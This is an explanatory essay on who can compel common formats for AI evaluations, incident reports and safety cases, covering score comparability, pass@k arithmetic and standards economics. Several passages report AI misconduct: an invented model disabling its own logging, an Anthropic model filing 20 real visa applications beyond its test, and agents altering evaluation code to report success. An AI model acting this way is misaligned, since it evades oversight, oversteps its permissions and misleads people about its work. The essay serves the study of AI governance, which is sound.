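# Who can compel common formats for AI evaluations, incident reports and safety cases

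## The three kinds of AI safety evidence and what a common format means

AI safety evidence is recorded information that people use to judge whether an AI model is safe enough to train, release, buy or keep in use. Most of it falls into three kinds. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. An incident report is a record of an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

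Companies, outside testers and governments all write such records, but in different formats. A reader comparing two companies' documents often cannot tell whose model is riskier. Several bodies have proposed common formats, meaning agreed ways of recording the evidence. Whether anyone can make companies use one is a separate and harder question.

### Evaluations

An evaluator gives Heron, an invented model, 100 tasks, each of which is to break into a small practice network and retrieve a hidden file. Heron retrieves 60 files. The evaluator records the score, the model version, the tools Heron had and the date.

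This is a capability evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes it from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way; red-team tests, which probe its safeguards; and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with, say, an internet search. In a capability test, the evaluator also has to decide how much effort to put into bringing out the model's abilities, with better prompts, more tools, more attempts or more computing time. The field calls this elicitation, and doing it poorly can make a model look less capable than it is.

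*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, Canada's industry ministry, lists developers, third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers as the people who run such tests. Developers usually publish their results in a system card or model report, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Managers use the results to decide on a release, regulators to assess a risk, and customers to choose a product. The US government has begun to use them for its own purchases. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists an agreement under which its AI testing centre supports evaluation during federal procurement. When results come in incompatible formats, the burden falls on these readers. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 proposal for a shared way of presenting results, centres its case on the fact that the people who build the tests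 do not bear that burden.

### Incident reports

During training, Heron is assigned to speed up a slow program. It finds that the logging software is using much of the machine's time and turns the logging off without being told to. An engineer notices after forty minutes. The company writes a one-page record of what Heron did, when staff noticed, which safeguard failed and what they changed.

Similar real events have reached the US government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

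Definitions of an incident report differ on who writes and reads it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it narrowly in its slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) as a formal notice, typically sent by a company to an authority within a fixed time after the event. The Forum distinguishes this from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge between companies and from the work of containing an incident as it happens. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include reports from users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident.

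The developer uses the record to decide what to repair before running the model again. Hoefer argues that evaluators can also learn from it which behaviour to test for, and insurers can learn which controls reduce risk. A court can use past reports to judge whether a failure was foreseeable.

### Safety cases

Before Heron goes on sale, its maker writes a longer document. It opens with an objective: the chance that Heron causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million a year. The maker then argues that Heron lacks the skills such an event would require, and cites its failures on tests in biology and chemistry. The 60 practice break-ins are awkward, so the maker adds an argument that real power grids and hospitals are much better defended than the practice networks. The case holds for one year, for customers who reach Heron through the company's own website,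 and only while monitoring is on. (The logging incident bears directly on that last condition.)

The death threshold comes from a sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). The paper divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release the system. Everyone involved presumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, which distinguishes a safety case from a collection of test results. A safety framework is a company's general plan for managing risk across all its frontier models, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting.

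Safety cases long predate their use in AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Engineers in such industries maintain a safety case from early design until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have mostly written about a document produced around the time of release. Anyone designing a common format for AI safety cases must first choose between these two conceptions.

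### The layers of a format

People can agree on a format at five layers, and agreement at one layer does not bring agreement at the next.

Definitions determine which events are recorded. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), has a "control incident" category. It covers events in which an AI agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. (The full term is "SI control incident", because the US government now calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Heron's forty minutes without a log fit this category. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm to health, critical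 infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. By that definition, the Heron episode is at most a hazard, which is something that could plausibly have led to an incident.

Near-misses cause more trouble because definitions classify them differently. The three US agencies put them in a separate category for events that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, while Wei and Heim count events that nearly caused harm as incidents. Three people counting in good faith from the same year's files could report three different totals, even before considering differences in national law.

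Required fields are the items that every record must contain. Perset and colleagues kept 29 of 88 candidate items from four existing frameworks and made seven of them mandatory, including a description, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the name of the AI system and the organisation that built it are optional, so a report can satisfy the framework without a separate entry identifying the system.

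A schema defines the data structure of a record by specifying, in machine-readable form, which fields it has and what values they may take. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a schema for evaluation results, written in JSON, a widely used text format for data. It has fields for the source of a result, how the tester accessed the model, the settings used to generate its answers and the meaning of the metric. These details are often scattered across papers, log files and code repositories, if anyone recorded them at all.

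The method of measurement is the procedure that produces the value in a field. For evaluations, that means the choice of tasks, the elicitation and the scoring. Governments are still drafting advice on these methods. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", and it offered its own draft for voluntary adoption. In November 2026 it asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*.

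Incident reports also have a measurement problem, though a less obvious one. Perset and colleagues provide a severity scale that runs from "hazard" to "disaster", but two companies can use it and grade the same event differently. The three US agencies advise each organisation to set up its own severity scoring, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work.

The route of submission covers where the record goes and how it gets there. Perset and colleagues define the data but allow different reporting interfaces. Submission routes vary widely across American industries. Wei and Heim describe MedWatch, the reporting system for medicines, as one main system with different forms for different reporters, while the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for people who work in aviation.

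Whether people report candidly can depend on who receives their reports. Wei and Heim note that a voluntary system meant for learning will fail if people must send their reports to an agency that might fine them for the contents. They found that few systems try to serve both learning and punishment, because the two aims call for opposite designs.

### Same form, different measurements

Suppose a rival company tests its own model, Plover, on the same 100 break-in tasks. Its staff fill in the same form as Heron's evaluator did, and enter the same benchmark, tools and metric, "tasks solved". The forms show a score of 60 for Heron and 40 for Plover, so Heron's hacking ability looks more dangerous.

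Heron's evaluator, however, let it try each task ten times and counted the task as solved if any attempt worked, while Plover had one attempt per task. If all the tasks are equally hard for a given model and the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on one attempt will solve a share 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ of the tasks when given ten attempts at each. Heron's 60% then implies a *p* of about 9%. Plover's *p* is 40%, and ten attempts would raise its score above 99%, so under these assumptions Plover is far more capable.

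If instead each model always solves certain tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts don't change its score, and Heron really is ahead by 60 to 40. A reader can't tell from the two forms which situation holds.

An extra field for the number of attempts would be an improvement because readers would see the mismatch between the scores. They would still need the result of every attempt, or a new test, to convert one score into the other. The International Network warns that the way evaluators combine attempts changes what they are measuring. It also asks them to record many other details, including how much reasoning effort they allowed, which provider ran the model, and whether the safeguards were on.

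Chance also limits how well scores can be compared. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. A rival that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better, even if both testers used the same procedure.

It is also unclear what "the same way" should mean. The International Network holds that scoring should always be the same across models, but it is more flexible about prompts and settings. A prompt that suits Heron may work poorly on Plover, so an evaluator who wants to know the most each model can do may have to prompt them differently.

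### Disclosing, using a form and measuring alike

A law, contract or industry pledge can impose a duty to disclose, to use a given form or to measure in a given way.

A duty to disclose only requires a company to tell somebody what it found, so Heron's maker could comply with two paragraphs and Plover's with a sixty-page annex. If both companies must use a given form, readers can find the score in the same place each time and see what a company left blank, but the problem of the ten attempts remains. A duty to measure in a given way addresses that problem, because both companies must then run the same tasks with the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule.

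None of these duties includes the others. A government could prescribe a test and let the company keep the results to itself. It could also require a strict format and keep every filing confidential. Confidentiality is sometimes sensible, since a full account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do the same. ISED therefore recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer.

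The drawbacks also differ. Disclosure can hurt the company because, as Hoefer points out, a candid incident report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. A form needs someone to maintain it. A prescribed test can go out of date, and ISED worries that an overly rigid approach would encourage gaming.

Most disputes about AI "standards" confuse these duties because people use the same word for all of them. A company that is asked for comparable results and points to the length of its system card is offering disclosure instead of measurement. The objection that testing methods change too quickly to freeze is a good argument against prescribing the test, but a poor one against requiring developers to report the number of attempts. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards because the method depends on fitting the argument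 to the system and its setting. That objection is much weaker against a rule that every safety case must state its scope.

### Producers, receivers and the open question

Developers hold most of the evidence because they have the models and logs and are the first to see what goes wrong in training. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, depend on the access they can get. Government institutes test models and write guidance. The American one is CAISSI, a centre at NIST called CAISI until 2026, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. CAISI combined its own tests with results the developer reported when it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office, supervise companies under a law.

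Public incident databases mostly rely on whatever information they can find. The AI Incident Database, among the best known along with AIAAIC and AVID, accepts submissions from anyone, but Wei and Heim report that most of its top contributors come from civil society and that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from an event. The OECD's monitor starts from press coverage because many incidents never become public, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page. Who should file reports is also partly unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), written after a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the matters still to clarify.

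People disagree about who can make all these producers use the same forms. One answer is regulators, who can write the form into law or into the rules made under it, as the European Union has started to do. American lawmakers have leaned towards compelling disclosure but leaving the form open, expecting companies and their readers to work out the details. Some people would give the job to standards bodies and international organisations, arguing that these have the technical knowledge and can work across borders. Others look to evaluators, large buyers and insurers, who can refuse to test, purchase or cover a model without the records they want. Still others think nobody can do it yet, and that trying now would lock in bad measurements.

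Recent AI incidents are one test of these answers, because several sets of rules apply to the same events. Health care and financial reporting are another, because people in both fields have spent decades trying, through persuasion and law, to get organisations to record the same things in the same way.

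## Why evaluation results from different laboratories are hard to compare

The forms for Heron and Plover, the two invented models, showed that both developers had run the same tasks and counted the ones solved. Published results for real models often include less information than that, and two connected projects have measured how much is missing.

*Every Eval Ever* collected more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and found them in 31 formats. In 98% of its rows, the platform that ran the model is unknown. *Evaluation Cards* draws on the same repository, so its findings are not independent evidence. It links each result to descriptions of the benchmark and the model, then checks for missing settings and conflicting scores. Its corpus in June 2026 held 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results from 30 organisations. (That is the abstract's count; the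 body of the paper has 101,955.)

To repeat a test, a second evaluator needs at least the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, *Evaluation Cards* also checks for the evaluation plan and its limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these items, and all of the agent results lacked both the plan and the limits. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' entries contained about a sixth of them.

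These figures describe what volunteers and software could gather from public sources, so a setting may well count as missing if a developer published it in a long PDF and nobody copied it across. But the check is also lenient, because it ignores hardware and random seeds.

Conflicts between scores are harder to count, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have scores from only one source. In 181 cases, several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the scores range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

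The 51.9% is a rough figure. The threshold doesn't account for chance variation, and the software used to match benchmark names was right only 77.4% of the time in a check, so some "conflicts" may be between different tests. One of the paper's own examples may also compare different models. It lists Llama 3.2 at 20.9% and 61.8% on the same exam, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the paper doesn't say which size either organisation tested.

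*Every Eval Ever* reports that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, had published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU, which covers many subjects. In 2023, researchers traced the gap to the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and collects its answers.

Evaluation programs sometimes use the same metric name for different quantities. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. *Every Eval Ever* reports a perplexity of 5.47 for one Llama 2 model with one program and 8.79 with another. The total error was identical, but the first program averaged it over tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the second over whole words.

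### How one model gets several scores

After picking a model, an evaluator makes a series of choices before publishing a score, starting with which copy of the model to test. A product name can cover several dated versions, and the companies that host a model may compress it to save money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Hosting can also fail outright. When the *Every Eval Ever* team re-ran some published tests, it found that one model, Pythia, had scored zero on a reasoning test because its official answers were blank. In the new run, Pythia produced answers and scored slightly above zero.

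Evaluators also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus gets no marks on a virology test, even if it could answer correctly. With safeguards off, the score is closer to what someone could get from a stolen or jailbroken copy, and with safeguards on it is closer to what an ordinary customer could get. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which covers models up to early 2025, found that OpenAI had published both kinds of result for its o1 model but not yet for o3. Comparing one company's score with safeguards off to another's with safeguards on mixes differences in the models' capabilities with the effect of refusals.

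The harness matters more for agents than for exams, because it also supplies the tools. *ShellBench* (2026) compared eleven models in five harnesses and cautions that changing the harness changes the prompt, tools and running environment together, so nobody can tell which of them caused a difference in scores. *Every Eval Ever* cites a test on which switching to the Claude Code harness substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. Because the effect varies by model, adding a few points for a weak harness would not reliably correct the scores.

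Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, also found that changing one setting at a time affected models differently. They gave two unnamed models hacking exercises and removed either the command-line tool or the Python tool. One model's success fell most sharply without the command line, while the other's was about the same whichever tool was removed. The first model did best at temperatures of about 0.85 to 1.0 and the second at 0.55, so testing both at any single temperature would have favoured one of them.

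Whether a model completes a task can depend on its computing budget. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the attack until the institute allowed at least 30 million tokens. In UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing budget, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain, and the researchers saw no levelling off. Yet the two models that Seah and colleagues tested on shorter exercises stopped benefiting from larger budgets before one million tokens. One of them ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but doubling its budget barely helped because it was repeating itself without making progress.

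Evaluators also put effort into the prompt. Rewriting the instructions until the model does well is a legitimate way to find out what it can do, provided the final score comes from questions that weren't used in the tuning. Using the same questions for both inflates the score, and the International Network lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Too little effort makes the score too low. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats its results as a conservative lower bound because the researchers used one simple harness and plain methods throughout.

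Finally, evaluators have to grade the answers, and many use another AI model to do it. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes an experiment with one grader and twelve versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the grader classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six models in the study, most of the variation came from rewording instructions that were supposed to mean the same thing. Agents can also corrupt the grading themselves. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists cases in which they changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

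### A wrong ranking, worked through

The number of attempts deserves separate treatment because its effect is easy to calculate and easy to calculate wrongly. For a task that a model solves with probability *p* on one attempt, the earlier calculation for ten attempts extends to any number *k*:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

It still assumes independent attempts, so it fails if the model carries notes from one attempt to the next.

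A benchmark has many tasks, each with its own *p*, so the formula should be applied to each task and the results averaged. Putting the average *p* into the formula gives a different and usually much higher answer. Real tests fall between the two extremes of the earlier example. Seah and colleagues ran two models repeatedly on 79 hacking tasks. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 39.

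Suppose, then, that Heron and Plover face a new set of 100 tasks of this mixed kind.

| | Heron | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | 25 | 30 |
| Tasks it sometimes solves | 45, with *p* = 15% | 40, with *p* = 40% |
| Tasks it never solves | 30 | 30 |
| Expected score, one attempt | 32 | 46 |
| Expected score, ten attempts | 61 | 70 |

Plover scores 14 points higher than Heron on hacking when each model gets one attempt, and 9 points higher when each gets ten. But Heron's developer allows ten attempts and publishes a score of 61, while Plover's developer allows one and publishes 46, so anyone who reads the two reports will conclude that Heron is better at hacking by 15 points.

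If a reader tried to correct for the different numbers of attempts by assuming that a model has the same chance of success, *p*, on every task, Heron's ten-attempt score of 61 would become a one-attempt score of about 9, when the true figure is 32. Plover's one-attempt score of 46 would become a ten-attempt score of nearly 100, when the true figure is 70. Either correction ranks the models correctly but greatly exaggerates the gap between them.

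Logs of individual attempts would solve the problem. If a model succeeded on *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Two successes in ten attempts give an estimated success rate of 20% for one attempt and 78% for five. Heron's developer could therefore have published a one-attempt score without rerunning the evaluation. Plover's developer can't use this formula to estimate a score for several attempts, because it ran only one attempt per task.

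The right number of attempts depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Allowing ten attempts better represents an intruder who can fail unnoticed and try again, but a single attempt is better if the first failure would expose the intruder. Readers need to know how many attempts a result reflects, and sometimes they don't. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* notes that a Google DeepMind model card didn't give the number of attempts for its hacking tests. The website's author had heard that it was at least ten.

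### Developers' reports on dangerous capabilities

Readers might most hope for comparable reports on chemical and biological tests, since several companies run these tests for the same reason and sometimes use the same questions. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. They marked each report against STREAM, a 28-item checklist of what an outside expert needs to know about such a test, and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

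No report from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusion about the model's abilities. Otherwise the reports omitted different details, which also makes them hard to compare. All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find the faults in laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but no confidence intervals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also used an early variant with slightly different questions.

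The answer format affected how two OpenAI models compared on a virology test. OpenAI asked its models to pick the one correct answer, and o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires them to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have hit a ceiling, which would explain why OpenAI's original report showed no progress between the two models.

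*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will also misstate the real risks in biology and hacking, though it extrapolates from experiments on other safety properties.

Other companies published much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares their reports, with entries for biological and chemical risks that range from numerical results with human and AI baselines to "Minimal details" and "No quantitative results". Companies with entries of the latter kind can't be shown to have worse results than others, because they published too little to compare.

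Developers know about the problem. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes Anthropic's remark that its scores on one set of tasks were "not directly comparable" to METR's. The critic guessed that Anthropic had done less to elicit the model's abilities, perhaps for a good reason, but complained that Anthropic hadn't explained why. These studies all concern models from 2025 or earlier, and newer reports may be fuller.

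### What happened when governments ran the same test

Three government institutes got different scores when they gave the same model the same test. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. The International Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), published the results. One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The model scored 89.9% when Singapore ran the test, 94.8% when Britain did and 96.4% when the United States did.

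The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that the differences came from limits on the length of the model's reasoning and from how their software extracted final answers from its output, not from the model's mathematical ability. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the British team recorded a score of 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The gap arose because the American team had spent longer on its prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two had used basic instructions. Each score is valid, but they measure slightly different things. Since no bug caused the gap, the scores would converge only if the teams agreed on how much effort to put into prompting.

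The American and British model reports, loosely speaking, would have differed by more than nine points on the same model, so a five-point gap between two companies' models may not mean that one model is better.

### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons are most reliable when one tester runs several models on the same tasks with the same setup. UK AISI does this with its suite of short hacking tasks, giving every developer's models 2.5 million tokens and estimating how long a task each can complete with 80% reliability. The ranking can still mislead at the top, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks and their estimates therefore have very wide error bars. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the institute keeps the token cap for comparability although it limits the models' success. The ranking is fair at 2.5 million tokens,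 but it may not be the one that matters against an attacker who can pay for more. Testing at several budgets, as the institute did with seven models in its study of multi-step attacks, shows more about how models compare when attackers can spend more.

Some comparisons between laboratories also remain valid. Extra attempts can raise a score but never lower it, so if Plover had scored 65 with one attempt and Heron 61 with ten, on the same tasks with the same marking, the difference in attempts could not have explained Plover's lead. A developer's comparison of a new model with its predecessor is also sound if the setup stayed the same and the test wasn't too easy. The comparison of o3 with o1 did not meet that condition.

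Headline scores from two companies' reports can't show which model is riskier, though this is the comparison people most want to make. The comparison is also biased, because a company that tries hard to bring out its model's abilities will report higher scores, making its model look more dangerous than that of a rival that made a casual attempt. Publishing scores without describing the test setup therefore penalises careful testing.

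Readers who can afford it can avoid this problem by running the tests themselves. *Every Eval Ever* puts the cost of reproducing the results in its collection at hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding repeated runs and the much more expensive tests of agents. A large government institute can pay to reproduce the results it needs. A hospital choosing between two models, or a legislator's assistant with only an afternoon, will use the headline score or ignore the evidence.

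The difficulty of comparing results may not matter much, because a few expert evaluators test models from several companies. They know not to trust a five-point gap, and governments consult them about the most dangerous systems. The three institutes resolved their disagreement over GSM8K in about two months. For the models and risks these experts cover, their judgement is more useful than any form a developer could fill in.

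Their coverage is limited, though. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) identified only three published joint exercises by the network's members, and the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. The experts of 2024 started with nearly the same method but got different answers, and they found out why because each could read the others' code and logs. An expert who has only two companies' reports lacks that material and is in much the same position as a non-expert.

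Even experts have not yet agreed on how to evaluate AI agents. The International Network's first guidance mostly leaves agents out, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agentic capabilities among the subjects the Network's members will take up next.

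## Why formats diverge and what power it takes to unite them

The three government institutes could trace their disagreement over GSM8K because each let the others read its code and logs. Rival developers have good reasons not to share that much, but they could still agree on a common format. This would save most of them work, since they could send the same record to every regulator and customer. Yet *Every Eval Ever* found published results in 31 formats.

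Economists have long studied why firms that would all gain from a common standard fail to adopt one. Their examples are modems, video discs and telephone networks, so the theory applies to safety records only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because a format, like those technologies, becomes more useful as more organisations adopt it. Readers need to learn only one format, and software written for one developer's records can read another's.

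### Two developers, two formats

Suppose Heron's maker records its tests in format H and Plover's maker uses format P. Each has written software for its format and has years of results in it. The table shows what each would gain per year, in millions of dollars, with Heron's maker first.

| | Plover's maker uses H | Plover's maker uses P |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's maker uses H | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Heron's maker uses P | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

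*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the choice of a technical standard as a game of this kind. Both makers do better with either common format than with separate ones. Once they share a format, neither gains by leaving it, so an agreement would need no enforcement. But each maker earns 2 more if the other gives way.

If the two makers choose at the same time without talking, they can easily end up with different formats. Let *q* be the chance that the rival insists on its own format. A maker then earns 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*) on average by insisting and 3*q* by giving way, and the two are equal when *q* is 5/6. If both makers insist with that probability, they share a format only 28% of the time and earn an average of 2.5 each, which is less than the 3 that a maker gets when they agree to use its rival's format.

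*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, where firms negotiate, with a market in which one firm moves first and hopes that the others follow. In the model, the committee is slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it does better overall despite the delay. It does better still if members can also act on their own while the talks go on.

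The makers could also keep their own formats and let somebody translate between them. Farrell and Simcoe call this a converter, and it is attractive because nobody has to agree in advance. The *Every Eval Ever* schema works roughly this way, but no converter can supply the number of attempts if the developer never published it.

### Critical mass

With more than two developers, each one's choice depends on how many others it expects to join. A simple rule is that a developer adopts the common format if

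*b* × *n* + *f* > *c*

where *b* is the benefit per other adopter, *n* the number of other adopters, *f* the fine for staying out and *c* the cost of switching. Park (2003), in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*, uses a similar rule, in which the number of others that each potential adopter needs to see measures its reluctance.

Suppose there are ten developers, and each one that adopts a common format gains $1 million for every other adopter. Switching costs $2.5 million for each of three small developers, $4.5 million for each of four medium-sized ones and $7.5 million for each of three large ones. If all ten switched, even the large developers would each come out $1.5 million ahead. But if nobody has switched, the first to do so pays the full cost and gains nothing, so everyone waits.

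Suppose that the three small developers and two of the medium-sized ones commit themselves anyway. The other two medium-sized developers see five adopters, which is enough for them, and they join. Adoption then stops at seven, because a large developer needs to see eight. Four committed adopters would not have been enough to bring in the other two, so five is the critical mass here. *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (Economides and Himmelberg, 1994) instead uses the term for the smallest network that can sustain itself, which here is seven.

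A fine lowers these thresholds.

| Fine for staying out | Other adopters needed: small, medium, large | Result if nobody has joined yet | Result if seven have joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 5, 8 | Nobody joins | Stays at seven |
| $1 million | 2, 4, 7 | Nobody joins | All ten join |
| $3 million | 0, 2, 5 | All ten join | All ten join |

The $3 million fine leads all ten developers to adopt the common format, so nobody pays it, although seven of them would rather pay than switch alone. The small developers switch first because of the fine. Their adoption persuades the medium-sized developers, and together they persuade the large ones.

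A $3 million subsidy for each adopter would change their decisions in the same way, but the government would have to pay it to all ten. Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, saw a role for government in these situations because one outcome is better for everyone than the others. Park describes their solution, which is cheaper, as a form of insurance. Here, the government could promise each adopter $8 million minus $1 million for every other adopter, with a minimum of zero. Joining is then worth at least $8 million to everyone, so all ten join and the government owes nothing.

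This works only if the government knows the developers' costs. If switching actually costs the large developers $12 million, they stay out, and the government owes $2 million to each of the other seven. Under Park's own scheme, the organiser needs only a rough idea of how costs are distributed. Every adopter pays a fixed fee and the adopters share a fixed prize, so each one's share is larger when fewer join. The organiser can break even on average, though not every time.

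### Getting out of a bad format

The same arithmetic that discourages developers from adopting a common format also discourages them from leaving it for a better one. Suppose all ten have adopted the format, which gives each developer $1 million a year for every other adopter, and someone invents one that would give $1.5 million. If all ten switched, each developer's annual benefit would rise from $9 million to $13.5 million, but a developer that switched alone would go from $9 million to nothing.

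A new standard can catch on too slowly when users can change over only gradually, because the early movers bear most of the burden of incompatibility. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) calls this "excess inertia". It calls the opposite problem "excess momentum", in which a new standard catches on too readily and strands the people who still rely on the old one.

Inertia does the most damage when people settle on a format before they know what is worth measuring, but economists disagree about how often this happens. Farrell and Simcoe discuss the QWERTY keyboard, which many cite as an inferior design that won because it came first. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence and argued that markets usually end up with the best technology when the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that anyone can easily settle the dispute, because a good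 test would have to give early leads to better and worse products at random. They also cite a suggestion by Cabral and Kretschmer that, when a wrong choice would be very costly, a government may do best to prolong the contest while everyone learns more. Some people make the same argument about formats for AI safety records.

### When a developer gains from being hard to compare

So far both makers have wanted a common format and disagreed only about which one. But in the earlier hacking example, Plover looked less dangerous than Heron only because its maker had allowed it fewer attempts, and a common format would expose that. Suppose the exposure would cost Plover's maker $4 million a year in lost customers and closer scrutiny. Its payoff from sharing a format falls from 3 to −1 if the format is H and from 5 to 1 if it is P. Both are worse than the 2 it gets from keeping the formats separate.

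Heron's maker could respond by copying format P. Plover's maker would then do best to change its format again or leave out the number of attempts. Farrell and Simcoe describe a similar fight between console makers. Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo games, and Nintendo blocked the converter by asserting its rights over an encryption chip in each new game.

Heron's maker could pay Plover's to cooperate, but only a format that raised their combined earnings would give them a gain to share. If a common format cost Plover's maker $3 million instead of $4 million, the two makers would earn $5 million in total with it and $4 million without it, so they could share the extra $1 million. At a cost of $4 million, they earn the same total either way. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, found that payments between firms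 make a common standard more likely, because without them any firm that would lose can veto it. But even when firms can pay each other freely, they may reject a standard that would be good for society, because some of the benefit goes to consumers. Here, readers would benefit from being able to compare the models, but they take no part in the makers' negotiation.

Their model also predicts that firms with large networks or good reputations will tend to oppose compatibility, while those with small networks or weak reputations will tend to favour it. For safety records, a developer that customers already trust would probably object, since it has the least to gain from letting them check its records.

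### Why silence does not always look bad

According to a well-known argument, nobody needs to force companies to disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, where higher is safer, and only the developers know them. Readers first assume that a silent developer is average, with a score of 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 publish. Readers now know that the silent ones average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes. The average falls to 20, and the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and readers can work out its score.

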